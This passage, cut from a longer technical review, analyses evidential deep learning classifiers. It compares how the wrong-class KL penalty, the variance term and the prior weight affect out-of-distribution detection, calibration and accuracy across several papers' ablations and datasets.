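| Remove the wrong-class penalty | +2.18 | +0.73, +1.73, +2.76 | +1.85 |
| Adjust the prior weight | +1.43 | −0.02, +0.34, +1.37 | +0.78 |

Removing the penalty helps in every pair. Removing the variance term makes no visible difference while the penalty is present, but adds 0.62 or 0.98 points once the penalty is gone. Chen and colleagues summarise the ablation by starting from Re-EDL and restoring one setting at a time. Restoring the penalty lowers the score by 1.73 points, the variance term by 0.98 and the prior weight by 0.34. This starting point gives the variance term its largest effect among the four pairs that test it.

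The "adjusted" rows may also differ in the constant, since the R-EDL row probably uses 0.1 while Re-EDL uses 0.8. The four rows with the standard prior weight don't have this problem. Among them, removing the variance term adds 0.04 or 0.62 points and removing the penalty adds 2.18 or 2.76, depending on whether the other term is present.

### Signal and noise

The standard deviations in the ablation lie between 0.8 and 1.8 points, so all four effects of the variance term are small compared with the variation between training runs. Averaging over five runs reduces that variation, and the difference between two rows has a standard error of roughly 0.7 to 1 point, assuming the runs are independent. None of the variance term's four effects exceeds one standard error, while three of the penalty's four effects exceed two standard errors.

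Pooling the four pairs reduces the standard error of each average effect to about 0.4 points. The variance term's average effect of 0.41 points is one standard error from zero, the prior weight's 0.78 is nearly two, and the penalty's 1.85 is more than four. These standard errors are probably too large, because each printed standard deviation is the average of the figures for the six datasets, and fluctuations on different datasets partly cancel in the mean.

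Results on the individual datasets support the same ordering. Removing the penalty raised AUPR on house numbers, CIFAR-100, traffic signs and places in all four pairs, with gains of 2.5 to 5.7 points on house numbers. Faces were the main exception, with AUPR falling in three pairs. Removing the variance term had a less consistent effect. With the penalty absent and the prior weight adjusted, it raised AUPR by about 2.6 points on house numbers and 2.5 on traffic signs, but lowered it by 1.4 on places. With the standard prior weight, it lowered AUPR on places by 1.8 points.

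At the standard prior weight, accuracy rose by almost two points when the penalty was removed. This may account for part of the penalty's effect, since a network that recognises familiar images better may also separate them better from unfamiliar ones. Higher accuracy can't explain the 1.73-point rise in AUPR from R-EDL to Re-EDL, because accuracy stayed at 90.1%.

If the variance term matters at all, it matters only without the penalty. A plausible reason is that the term has the most influence on ambiguous images, where the penalty suppresses the evidence that the term rewards. The ablation doesn't test this explanation, which would require separate results for ambiguous and clear images.

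### Effects on the amount of evidence

The original criticism of the variance term was that it inflates evidence, but AUPR measures only ranking. Comparing average total evidence in the two models without the penalty provides a rough check on that criticism. Standard EDL without the penalty assigned an average of 1,172 units to familiar images and 471 to unfamiliar ones. Re-EDL, which lacks both the penalty and the variance term, assigned 861 and 302.

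These totals use different units because Re-EDL adds 0.8 for each class. Dividing its evidence by 0.8 gives 1,076 and 378 in the units of standard EDL. In those units, removing the variance term lowered evidence by about 8% on familiar images and 20% on unfamiliar ones. The 8% drop is close to the 6% estimated from the slopes of the two error terms for clearly labelled images.

Neither reduction lowers absolute overconfidence much. At the average evidence on unfamiliar images, the uncertainty mass rises only from 0.021 to 0.026. Keeping the variance term and adding the penalty instead raises it to 0.257, so the penalty limits evidence far more.

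R-EDL may even be more overconfident than standard EDL in this sense. Chen and colleagues measured an average of 9.5 units of evidence on unfamiliar images for the version with the penalty. If that model used $c=0.1$, as its other results suggest, its uncertainty mass at that average is $1/10.5$, or 0.095, well below the 0.257 of standard EDL. With $c=0.8$ it would be 0.46. The raw evidence is lower than in standard EDL either way, so comparing evidence alone would not reveal the difference in uncertainty mass.

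### The first baseline was too weak

The R-EDL paper reported a much larger improvement over standard EDL than the later experiments support. On CIFAR-10 against house numbers, Chen and colleagues gave these AUPR figures in 2024:

| Model | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| R-EDL | 85.00 ± 1.22 | 87.73 ± 0.31 |
| R-EDL with the variance term restored | 84.04 ± 1.66 | 87.59 ± 0.39 |
| R-EDL with the standard prior weight | 83.24 ± 1.25 | 86.95 ± 0.37 |
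| Standard EDL | 79.12 ± 3.69 | 84.18 ± 0.74 |

Restoring the variance term lowers R-EDL's score on house numbers by 0.96 points, and restoring the standard prior weight lowers it by 1.76. Restoring both turns R-EDL back into standard EDL and lowers the score by 5.88 points, more than twice the sum of the separate drops. Taken at face value, this means each setting does far more harm when the other is present.

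For the Re-EDL paper, Chen and colleagues retrained the key baselines under consistent settings. Standard EDL's AUPR on house numbers rose from 79.12 to 82.32, and its accuracy from 83.6% to 88.5%. R-EDL's AUPR lead shrank from 5.88 points to 2.68, which is almost exactly the sum of the AUPR drops measured separately for the variance term and the prior weight, so the apparent interaction between the two seems to have come from a poorly trained baseline. On CIFAR-100, the lead fell from 3.55 points to 0.60.

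After the retraining, R-EDL also lost its lead of about two points over the Fisher-information method of Deng and colleagues on house numbers, leaving the two nearly level at 85.00 and 84.97. Averaged over six unfamiliar datasets, R-EDL was still 1.7 points ahead.

Even the measured effect of the variance term changed between the papers. In the later ablation, the model with the variance term, the penalty and an adjusted prior weight scored 84.77 on house numbers, so restoring the term to R-EDL lowers the score by 0.23 points instead of 0.96. The two versions of that model differ by 0.73 points, about as large as the effect being measured.

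### Varying the strength of the penalty

If the penalty harms detection, a weaker penalty should do less harm. Chen and colleagues tested this by training both models with a range of penalty weights. They held each weight constant from the first epoch, whereas the usual objective increases it gradually. The weights below are rounded.

| Penalty weight | EDL accuracy (%) | EDL mean OOD AUPR | Re-EDL accuracy (%) | Re-EDL mean OOD AUPR |
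|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.20 | 84.50 | 90.13 | 85.46 |
| 0.001 | 90.12 | 84.79 | 90.06 | 84.41 |
| 0.005 | 90.21 | 83.97 | 90.19 | 83.81 |
| 0.01 | 90.22 | 82.80 | 89.86 | 83.06 |
| 0.05 | 90.15 | 82.80 | 90.40 | 83.20 |
| 0.1 | 90.22 | 82.88 | 90.34 | 83.16 |
| 0.5 | 89.47 | 82.86 | 24.29 | 51.43 |
| 1 | 74.99 | 76.13 | 13.13 | 43.86 |
| 5 | 32.52 | 46.54 | 12.05 | 40.33 |

Most of the drop in EDL's AUPR has already occurred at a penalty weight of 0.01, a hundredth of the usual final value, and the score barely changes between 0.01 and 0.5. Re-EDL also levels off at about 0.01. Halving the weight would therefore not improve AUPR.

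The slopes of the loss help explain this plateau. For a correctly classified image in the earlier three-class example, the full penalty pushed down wrong-class evidence about 140 times as strongly as the squared error did. At a hundredth of its full strength, the penalty would still push slightly harder than the squared error. Once the penalty has removed most of the wrong-class evidence, increasing its weight has little further effect.

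At high weights, both models stop learning to classify. Re-EDL's accuracy falls to 24% at a weight of 0.5 and then to about 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. EDL tolerates higher weights, but loses 15 points of accuracy at a weight of 1.

With the usual schedule, which reaches the same weight of 1 after ten epochs, standard EDL achieves 88.5% accuracy and R-EDL 90.1%. The collapse therefore comes from applying a strong penalty at the start, before the network can tell the classes apart. Sensoy and colleagues phased in the penalty to prevent this. The sweep doesn't explain why Re-EDL fails at lower weights than EDL.

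The sweep gives no standard deviations, so small differences mean little. For example, EDL scores 0.29 points higher at a weight of 0.001 than at zero, which is well within the variation between runs. The drop of about 1.7 points at 0.01 is more convincing because it recurs at the next three weights.

### Comparison with softmax

Chen and colleagues also compared the evidential output with an ordinary softmax output, training both with plain squared error and no variance term or penalty. Mean OOD AUPR was 81.30 for softmax and 85.46 for the evidential output (Re-EDL). They attribute the improvement to projected probability, which they call the essential part of EDL.

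They then changed the two parts of that output separately. Replacing the exponential function in softmax with softplus raised AUPR to 83.48. Keeping the exponential but adding a constant to each class score gave 82.39. Both changes preserve information about the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards, and combining them worked best. The projected probability also outperformed softmax with cross-entropy, scoring 84.56 against 80.33.

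An evidential output with the standard prior weight and plain squared error scores 85.12, which is 3.8 points above softmax. Adding the variance term and the wrong-class penalty, as standard EDL does, lowers the score to 82.32, only one point above softmax. On these datasets, the two terms remove nearly three quarters of the evidential output's gain over softmax, and in the ablation most of that drop comes from the penalty.

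Calibration on familiar images doesn't follow the same order. Expected calibration error was 11.6% for standard EDL, 5.7% for Re-EDL and 3.5% for R-EDL. Temperature scaling, which divides a trained softmax classifier's logits by a single fitted number, achieved 1.1%, but its mean OOD AUPR was 82.1, slightly below standard EDL's. Chen and colleagues consider ranking the better test of uncertainty. They note that a classifier that always predicts the same class with 50% confidence would be perfectly calibrated on a balanced two-class dataset, though its confidence would carry no information.

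### Results on other data

In other tests by Chen and colleagues, both corrected versions improved on EDL. For networks trained on handwritten digits, AUPR against Japanese characters was 96.3 for EDL, 98.7 for R-EDL and 99.0 for Re-EDL. They also applied both versions to an existing evidential method for recognising actions in video. The area under the curve for detecting unknown actions rose from 77.1 to 77.9 with R-EDL and 78.0 with Re-EDL on one dataset, and from 81.5 to 82.3 and 82.4 on another. In these experiments, unlike on CIFAR-10, the second correction adds less than the first. But R-EDL changes the variance term and the prior weight together, so we can't tell from these results which change mattered.

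Other researchers have compared EDL and Re-EDL as complete methods, using a different network and different images. In the blood-cell experiments in *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*, Re-EDL raised the average AUROC from 29.9% to 56.6% and classification accuracy from 82.7% to 86.0%. The improvement is large, but an AUROC of 56.6% is only slightly better than chance, and the comparison changes all three settings at once.

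### An independent test on speech

*Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* comes closer to testing the two terms separately. Its models recognise spoken commands from 30 classes. A plug-in loss is an ordinary loss applied to the projected probabilities, so for squared error it is the expected squared error without the variance term. The experiments cover squared error and cross-entropy, and include one model trained on expected cross-entropy without the wrong-class penalty.

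The test covers wrong answers on familiar commands and includes no unfamiliar sounds. The classifier withholds its answer when its uncertainty, measured as either vacuity (uncertainty mass) or the entropy of the projected probabilities, exceeds a threshold. For each model, the researchers chose the threshold that accepted the most recordings while keeping accuracy on the accepted ones at 99.0%, 99.5% or 99.9%. They reported the share of all recordings that the model accepted and classified correctly.

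The table shows that share, in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Training loss | Wrong-class penalty | Vacuity, 99.0% target | Vacuity, 99.9% target | Entropy, 99.9% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected squared error | Yes | 94.9 | 80.9 | 80.9 |
| Plug-in squared error | None listed | 94.9 | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| Expected cross-entropy | Yes | 95.7 | 81.6 | 81.6 |
| Plug-in cross-entropy | None listed | 95.7 | 83.6 | 83.6 |
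| Expected cross-entropy | No | 89.3 | 47.1 | 75.6 |

The plug-in losses perform about as well as the expected losses. At the strictest target, their results are 1.6 and 1.9 points higher, but the standard deviation between runs is about 2.5 to 3.3 points. This fits the CIFAR-10 finding that removing the variance term changes little.

It is unclear whether the plug-in models were trained with the wrong-class penalty. The paper's list of model variants shows no penalty for them, but their results are almost the same whether uncertainty is measured by vacuity or entropy. This is also true of the penalised models, and the results are quite unlike those of the model explicitly trained without the penalty. On CIFAR-10, two uncertainty scores similarly agreed for R-EDL, which has the penalty, but not for Re-EDL, which doesn't. If the plug-in models had the penalty, comparing them with the models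 trained on expected losses isolates the effect of the variance term. Otherwise, the comparison removes both terms together, and opposite effects could cancel.

The penalty has a much larger effect here, and in the opposite direction from the CIFAR-10 result. Without it, the share of recordings accepted and correctly classified at the strictest target falls from 81.6% to 47.1% when vacuity sets the threshold. With entropy, the share falls only to 75.6%, and the unpenalised results vary so much between runs that this smaller difference could be noise. Adding the penalty to an ordinary softmax classifier also raises the share when vacuity sets the threshold, from 62.0% to 80.4%.

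The difference between the two measures makes sense because entropy reflects conflicting evidence for two commands, but vacuity doesn't. The penalty lowers the total evidence on such recordings, so vacuity becomes a better indicator of mistakes.

This effect also explains why the benefit reported in *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* doesn't contradict the CIFAR-10 ablation on unfamiliar inputs. A low total for ambiguous but familiar recordings helps to catch errors, but it also makes those recordings harder to distinguish from sounds outside the 30 classes. The speech experiments didn't include such sounds.

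On CIFAR-10, however, the penalty made almost no difference to how well standard EDL detected its own mistakes. The speech result may depend on the cross-entropy loss, or on the 99.9% accuracy requirement, under which a handful of confident errors can greatly worsen the result. AUPR averages over all thresholds, so it is less sensitive to such errors.

Two details of the training also complicate the speech comparison. Models without the penalty used weight decay, which shrinks the network's weights during training, while models with the penalty did not. Training also stopped after 200 epochs, but the penalty's coefficient was due to reach 1 only after 400 epochs for cross-entropy and 600 for squared error, so it ended at one half and one third.

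### A result in the opposite direction

Ni and colleagues did test unfamiliar inputs, and found that EDL's penalty helped the classifier based on possibility theory detect them. They trained the classifier without any penalty, with EDL's KL penalty, and with their own penalty on squared parameters. On a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes have far fewer training images than others, the mean AUPR for detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs was 57.5 without a penalty, 65.8 with EDL's and 68.3 with theirs. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 71.5, 73.7 and 76.2.

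The gain of 8.3 points on the unbalanced dataset is larger than any average effect in the Re-EDL ablation and has the opposite sign. The standard deviations were 1.7 and 2.7, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Accuracy on that dataset rose by less than one point, so better classification leaves most of the improvement in detection unexplained. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose by five points and AUPR by two, so better classification could explain more of the gain.

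This classifier doesn't output a Dirichlet distribution and uses a different main loss, so the result doesn't overturn the comparisons within EDL. The training data also differ. Some classes in the first dataset have few examples, and the second dataset has only 500 images per class. Liu and colleagues also report better detection of house numbers with a KL penalty than without one (87.3 against 86.0), but their penalty applies to all classes, so it limits evidence for the target class too.

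## When suppressing wrong-class evidence helps

In the CIFAR-10 ablation, the networks were trained on thousands of images per class, and the unfamiliar inputs were clean pictures from unrelated datasets. Results for the wrong-class penalty are better with noisy images, small training sets and adversarial attacks. But several of the favourable comparisons change something else along with the penalty.

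### Noisy images

Chen and colleagues added random noise to the CIFAR-10 test images at eight strengths, then measured accuracy on the noisy images and how well uncertainty separated them from clean ones. Unlike R-EDL, Re-EDL drops the penalty. The table shows five of the eight strengths.

| Noise (standard deviation) | R-EDL accuracy (%) | Re-EDL accuracy (%) | EDL detection AUPR | R-EDL detection AUPR | Re-EDL detection AUPR |
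|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 87.54 | 87.37 | 52.78 | 53.48 | 53.18 |
| 0.050 | 76.35 | 75.76 | 62.75 | 64.19 | 62.69 |
| 0.100 | 45.70 | 44.22 | 79.10 | 82.97 | 80.24 |
| 0.150 | 28.47 | 27.00 | 83.77 | 90.50 | 87.16 |
| 0.200 | 20.83 | 19.90 | 86.45 | 93.50 | 89.76 |

R-EDL detects noise better than Re-EDL at every strength, and its lead grows from 0.3 to 3.7 points. At strength 0.100, the lead is about two and a half standard errors. The eight results probably come from the same five trained networks, so they aren't independent confirmations.

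The penalty may not be the cause of R-EDL's lead over Re-EDL. On CIFAR-10, the prior weight added to the evidence for each class is probably 0.1 in R-EDL, while it is 0.8 in Re-EDL. Standard EDL also has the penalty, yet at the strongest noise it trails R-EDL by 7 points and Re-EDL by more than 3. EDL and R-EDL differ only in the variance term and the prior weight, so those two settings can change the result by more than R-EDL's lead over Re-EDL.

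Chen and colleagues suggest that the wrong-class penalty works like ordinary L1 or L2 regularisation. Those methods penalise large weights, which makes a network less likely to fit quirks of its training data. The wrong-class penalty applies to the outputs instead, and smaller outputs reduce the need for large weights. On CIFAR-10, outputs were much smaller with the penalty.

If this were the whole explanation, R-EDL should also classify noisy images better. It does at every noise strength, but by at most 1.5 points, which is less than one standard error at strength 0.100. Training Re-EDL with a direct penalty on the weights would be a better test. The earlier speech experiments hint at the result, because the model without the penalty on wrong-class evidence had a direct penalty on its weights, and its uncertainty mass was still much worse at detecting its mistakes.

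A more specific explanation is that noise makes familiar images ambiguous, and the penalty raises uncertainty on ambiguous images, which this test rewards. High uncertainty is also appropriate for the noisy images, since R-EDL classifies only 21% of them correctly at the strongest noise.

### A few images per class

In their few-shot tests, Chen and colleagues trained a single layer on top of a pretrained network that converted each photograph into features. They used 1, 5 or 20 training images from each of five or ten classes. The unfamiliar inputs were photographs of birds. Each result is an average over 10,000 randomly drawn tasks, so the sampling error is about 0.1 points. The scores below use uncertainty mass.

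| Classes | Images per class | R-EDL AUPR | Re-EDL AUPR | Constant added per class (R-EDL, Re-EDL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 74.84 | 75.61 | 0.7, 0.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 84.22 | 83.35 | 0.2, 0.1 |
| 5 | 20 | 85.57 | 86.06 | 0.3, 1.2 |
| 10 | 1 | 73.08 | 71.39 | 0.8, 0.8 |
| 10 | 5 | 83.37 | 83.33 | 0.6, 0.3 |
| 10 | 20 | 82.72 | 84.09 | 0.7, 0.3 |

Both methods average 80.6 across the six tasks. Chen and colleagues speculate that small training sets require more generalisation, so the penalty's benefit offsets the harm it does elsewhere.

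Only the task with ten classes and one image per class uses the same constant for both methods. There the penalty adds 1.7 points, even though accuracy is 0.7 points lower. With 20 images per class, Re-EDL scores higher in both tasks. These results fit the idea that the penalty helps when data are scarce, but the five-class task with one image per class contradicts it, and differing constants could produce gaps of this size. R-EDL beats standard EDL by 5 to 9 points across the six tasks. Since both have the penalty, this larger gain comes from the variance term, the prior weight or both.

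### Adversarial attacks

Pandey, Choi and Yu make a stronger case for the penalty in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*. They trained evidential networks on CIFAR-100 with different penalty weights, then attacked the test images with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that increases the loss.

The main loss for these networks is the negative logarithm of the labelled class's projected probability. It has no variance term, so differences between the networks come from the penalty alone.

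Accuracy fell as the attack grew stronger. Without the penalty, uncertainty mass stayed low, so the network made wrong predictions with high total evidence. With a larger penalty weight, uncertainty mass rose with the attack, but accuracy was lower.

Pandey and colleagues saw the same overconfidence without an attack. They adapted a face-restoration model that picks the best of 1,024 stored codes for each part of an image. Without the penalty, the model's uncertainty mass stayed between 0.0015 and 0.005, which corresponds to a total strength of roughly 200,000 to 700,000, and its most confident choices were no more reliable than the others. A penalty weight of 0.01 was enough to make the relation between uncertainty and accuracy more sensible.

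Like the CIFAR-10 measurements, the attack results show that the penalty reduces absolute overconfidence. They don't establish whether it improves ranking, because even without the penalty, attacked images could have had less evidence than clean ones.

### How too much penalty stops learning

Pandey and colleagues also explain why accuracy suffers. A network learns from an image by adjusting its logits, and the chain rule splits the signal for each logit into two factors:

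$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial f_k}=\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial e_k}\cdot\frac{\partial e_k}{\partial f_k}.$$

The first factor measures how much the loss would change with more evidence for class $k$. The second measures how much the evidence changes with the logit. For ReLU, this second factor is exactly zero whenever the logit is negative, while for softplus and the exponential function it approaches zero as the evidence does but never reaches it.

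Suppose a ten-class network gives an image labelled "cat" a logit of −8 for every class. With the logarithmic loss, the first factor for "cat" is about −0.9, which pushes strongly towards more evidence. The softplus slope at −8 is about 0.0003, so their product, the gradient on the "cat" logit, is only about −0.0003. A softmax classifier with the same logits would have a gradient of about −0.9, roughly 3,000 times as large.

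The penalty pushes images into this region because each image pushes down the evidence for every class but its own. With 100 equally common classes, 99% of the images push down the evidence for any given class. A network that can't yet tell which images belong to that class can reduce the penalty most easily by lowering the class's evidence on every image. Once an image has almost no evidence for any class, its label has almost no effect on training. The penalty can't reverse this, because it never rewards evidence for the labelled class.

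Other images still change the shared weights, so an image can leave the zero-evidence region by accident. Pandey and colleagues show that it can also stay there. They trained an evidential network with ReLU and squared error on four handwritten digits. The network soon produced no evidence for any class on two of them, and its accuracy was still 50% after 100 iterations. A softmax network learned all four. The experiment had no wrong-class penalty, so EDL has this weakness even without the penalty, and the penalty makes it worse.

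On CIFAR-100, a penalty weight of 1 reduced the accuracy of a standard evidential network to 34.3%. The network's expected calibration error was only 1.6%, because its predictions for many images were nearly uniform and seldom correct. The same mechanism probably explains why Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models collapsed when trained with a strong penalty from the first epoch.

### Rewarding evidence for the correct class

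The proposed remedy adds a signal that doesn't pass through the vanishing slope. Pandey and Yu introduced it for the exponential evidence function in *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples* (2023). The generalised version, called GRED, also covers softplus and adds the following term for an image labelled $y$:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{cor}}=\begin{cases}-u\,f_y & \text{if } f_y<0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

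Training treats the uncertainty mass $u$ in this term as a constant. Otherwise the network could reduce the term by adding evidence for any class, including a wrong one. The term's slope with respect to the correct logit is $-u$, which is close to −1 when there is almost no evidence. For the cat image above, the term raises the upward signal on that logit from 0.0003 to about 1.

This works against the 2018 aim of removing all evidence from images the network cannot classify. The conflict is limited because the term has no effect once the correct logit reaches zero. With softplus, a logit of zero gives only 0.69 units of evidence, so the term can't cause the very large amounts of evidence found on clear images.

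With the penalty weight at 1, GRED kept about 70% accuracy on CIFAR-100, but underconfidence gave it a calibration error of 26.4%. In standard training with softplus, the term raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.5 points on four datasets, so few images seem to be trapped there.

The effect was much larger with five training images for each of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes. Pandey and colleagues adapted a large pretrained image network to this task and used images of house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs. With a penalty weight of 1, GRED raised AUROC from 0.633 to 0.882.

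Both networks had the penalty, so that result gives little evidence about whether the penalty helps. The added term also raised accuracy in this setting from about 49% to 77% with the exponential function, and much of the better detection may come from better classification. The score was the top projected probability, so the experiment doesn't show how well uncertainty mass would have worked.

### A penalty that works in one model and ruins another

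DAPPr, a classifier Ni and colleagues based on possibility theory, gives the best evidence that a wrong-class penalty can improve detection of unfamiliar inputs. Besides the gains on CIFAR-100 and the unbalanced CIFAR-10, they report an ablation on 200 bird species and 120 dog breeds. They average AUPR over three unfamiliar datasets.

| Model | Birds: accuracy (%) | Birds: OOD AUPR | Dogs: accuracy (%) | Dogs: OOD AUPR |
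|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPPr, no penalty | 49.60 | 53.73 | 58.07 | 72.95 |
| DAPPr, EDL's KL penalty | 49.84 | 61.52 | 58.92 | 75.40 |
| DAPPr, its own squared penalty | 55.95 | 72.23 | 61.59 | 85.53 |
| EDL, DAPPr's squared penalty | 0.78 | 46.57 | 1.53 | 55.79 |

On birds, EDL's KL penalty raised AUPR by 7.8 points while accuracy barely changed, so better classification can't explain the gain. But EDL trained with DAPPr's penalty did only slightly better than chance, whereas standard EDL reached 44% on birds and 53% on dogs.

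DAPPr has the same outputs as EDL, adding 1 to softplus evidence and using $K/S$ as its uncertainty score. It differs in how it interprets the parameters and in its main loss. Unlike a probability distribution, whose values must total 1 across the possible answers, a possibility function only needs a maximum of 1, so it can express complete ignorance by equalling 1 everywhere.

DAPPr's training target assigns a plausibility to each probability vector $p$ for an image. Ni and colleagues define this plausibility by how well the training data can be fit by a network whose settings produce $p$ for that image. They assume that a large network can fit any single image without affecting the rest. The other images then don't affect the plausibility of $p$, which is just $p_y$, the probability that $p$ gives to the label. For a cat image, complete certainty in "cat" has a plausibility of 1, and even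 odds have a plausibility of 0.5. They note that the assumption fails when identical images have different labels.

The loss penalises the network at the point where its possibility function most exceeds this target. Inserting their formula for that point gives a loss with the same gradient as

$$h(S)-h(\alpha_y),\qquad h(x)=x\ln x-(x-1)\ln(x-1).$$

This loss is close to $-\ln(\alpha_y/S)$, which Pandey and colleagues use, when the parameters are large. It has no separate variance term, but it still rewards narrowness on ambiguous images. With two equally common labels, for example, it falls from 0.86 at parameters $(2,2)$ to 0.72 at $(10,10)$. Ni and colleagues added their penalty to stop the function from becoming arbitrarily narrow around the label. But the penalty leaves out the labelled class, so on clear images more evidence for that class always lowers the loss.

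The main practical difference between DAPPr and EDL is how strongly they pull towards the label. In a 200-class network whose logits all start at zero, the loss slope for target evidence is about −0.89 in DAPPr and −0.006 in EDL with squared error. DAPPr's penalty weight for birds was 0.0002. At the start of training, averaged over all images, a penalty of that weight pushes a class's evidence down 23 times as hard as the labels pull it up in EDL, but only 0.15 times as hard in DAPPr. EDL's collapse is unsurprising if Ni and colleagues used the same weight for it.

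The number of classes can't be the only reason, because EDL with DAPPr's penalty still reached 42.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100, close to standard EDL's 45.9%. The penalty phases in over ten epochs on both datasets, which is about 7,400 weight updates on CIFAR-100 but only 210 on the much smaller bird dataset. That leaves the bird model little time to learn the classes before the penalty reaches full strength.

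Ni and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that DAPPr's penalty is specific to the possibilistic framework. EDL's penalty also helps DAPPr, and DAPPr's penalty severely harms EDL on only two of the four datasets. The balance between the penalty and the main loss may therefore matter more than the theory behind either.

### Why the reports disagree

The comparisons differ in how well they isolate the penalty:

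| Comparison | Change in AUPR with a KL penalty | Other differences |
|---|---|---|
| Standard EDL, CIFAR-10 | −2.2 | None |
| R-EDL and Re-EDL, noise of 0.100 | +2.7 | Probably the added constant |
| R-EDL and Re-EDL, ten classes, one image each | +1.7 | None listed |
| R-EDL and Re-EDL, other few-shot tasks | −1.4 to +0.9 | The added constant |
| DAPPr, birds | +7.8 | None, but the main loss is not EDL's |

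The amount of training data is the most promising explanation. Adding the KL penalty to DAPPr raised AUPR by 7.8 points on the bird dataset (about 27 training images per class), 2.5 on the dog dataset (90), 2.2 on CIFAR-100 (475) and 8.3 on the unbalanced CIFAR-10. The ablation in which the penalty hurt EDL used about 4,750 images per class. However, the datasets also differ in their classes and networks, and the main loss differed between the cases where the penalty helped and the one where it hurt. Training DAPPr without a penalty on the full CIFAR-10, or EDL without one on the birds, would separate these explanations.

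The kind of shift matters too, because with noise and adversarial changes the images to be flagged are altered familiar ones.

Penalty weights aren't comparable across papers. A weight of 0.01 was enough to lower EDL's AUPR on CIFAR-10 and to make the face-restoration model's uncertainty informative, but the two models use different losses, and the first has 10 classes while the second has 1,024.

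The measured harm from the penalty depends on the score used. On CIFAR-10, moving from R-EDL to Re-EDL raises mean AUPR by 1.7 points when inputs are scored by uncertainty mass, but by only 0.7 when they are scored by top projected probability. Experiments that score inputs by top probability, as Pandey and colleagues do, can therefore miss much of the harm.

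## Penalising evidence for every class

On a clearly labelled image, evidence for the correct class can grow without limit whether or not the network has a wrong-class penalty, because that penalty leaves out the labelled class. Several recent methods keep a KL penalty but remove the mask:

$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl[D(p\mid\alpha)\,\big\|\,D(p\mid 1,\dots,1)\bigr].$$

This all-class penalty rises with evidence for any class. For the earlier image labelled "cat", with 10 units of evidence for "cat" and 4 for "dog", the wrong-class penalty was 1.24 and the all-class penalty is 1.99. If the evidence for "cat" rises to 100 units, the wrong-class penalty stays at 1.24, but the all-class penalty rises to 5.52.

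### A finite best amount of evidence

Liu and colleagues derive this penalty from the Bayesian update behind EDL, whose prior Dirichlet distribution has parameters $\alpha_0$, usually all equal to 1. Observing the label $y$ multiplies the prior density by $p_y$, the probability of that label, which adds 1 to the labelled class's parameter. Raising $p_y$ to a power $\tau$ makes the label count as $\tau$ observations:

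$$p_y^{\tau}\,D(p\mid\alpha_0)\;\propto\;D(p\mid\alpha_0+\tau y).$$

Training should bring the network's Dirichlet distribution close to this one. The logarithm of the target density is the log prior plus $\tau\ln p_y$, minus a constant $\ln Z$, so the divergence splits into

$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl[D(p\mid\alpha)\,\big\|\,D(p\mid\alpha_0+\tau y)\bigr]=\mathrm{KL}\bigl[D(p\mid\alpha)\,\big\|\,D(p\mid\alpha_0)\bigr]+\tau\,\mathbb{E}[-\ln p_y]+\ln Z.$$

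Dividing by $\tau$ and dropping the constant gives the training loss:

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb{E}[-\ln p_y]+\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl[D(p\mid\alpha)\,\big\|\,D(p\mid\alpha_0)\bigr].$$

This loss is expected cross-entropy plus a penalty on evidence for every class, with weight $1/\tau$. A KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the loss on one training sample is lowest when $\alpha=\alpha_0+\tau y$. The best output is therefore $\tau$ units of evidence for the labelled class and none for the others.

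With ten classes and $\tau=10$, the total strength is 20 and the uncertainty mass is 0.5. The projected probability of the correct class is only 11/20, or 0.55, however clear the image is.

The argument gives a simple formula for the best amount of evidence only with the logarithmic loss. With expected squared error, the best amount is still finite but must be found numerically. The table compares the two losses for a clear image and ten classes. The squared-error figures assume that only the labelled class receives evidence.

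| Penalty weight | Log loss: evidence | Uncertainty mass | Top probability | Squared error: evidence | Uncertainty mass | Top probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 5.3 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.09 | 0.92 | 38 | 0.21 | 0.81 |

### A setting that fixes the uncertainty

One objection to this loss is that the choice of $\tau$ also determines how uncertain the network will be. For the coin that landed heads seven times in ten tosses, the loss with $\tau=10$ gives a Dirichlet distribution with parameters $(8,4)$, the same as the Bayesian answer. But after 700 heads in 1,000 tosses it still gives $(8,4)$, while the Bayesian answer is $(701,301)$. The loss matches the Bayesian answer for ten tosses only because $\tau$ happens to equal the number of tosses.

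Jürgens and colleagues derive their "uncertainty budget" by rewriting the penalised loss as a constrained problem. The network fits the labels as well as it can while its total uncertainty over the training points stays at a level set by the penalty weight. Their theorem is fairly weak, since it shows only that for any source of data, some weight gives the wrong uncertainty at some input. But in their one-variable experiment, none of six weights between 0 and 0.5 brought the predicted distributions close to the reference.

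A sharper result comes from Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, who worked out what the loss favours when an input can carry different labels. If $\eta(x)$ is the vector of true label probabilities for input $x$, then with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network the best parameters are

$$\alpha(x)=\alpha_0+\tau\,\eta(x).$$

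The elements of $\eta(x)$ sum to 1, so every input receives $\tau$ units in total. With $\tau=10$, a clear cat gets 10 units for "cat", and a blurred animal that annotators label "cat" or "dog" equally often gets 5 for each, so both have the same uncertainty mass. This is an advantage over the wrong-class penalty, which makes the blurred animal look unfamiliar. The advantage is smaller with squared error, where a penalty weight of 0.1 in the ten-class network gives a best total of about 2.3 units for the blurred animal and 5.3 for the clear cat.

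The formula does not include the number of training samples. When Shen and colleagues trained evidential networks on progressively larger datasets, test accuracy rose but average uncertainty about the class probabilities barely changed. They also found that the networks' estimates of label ambiguity changed with the penalty weight, which is consistent with the top probabilities in the table.

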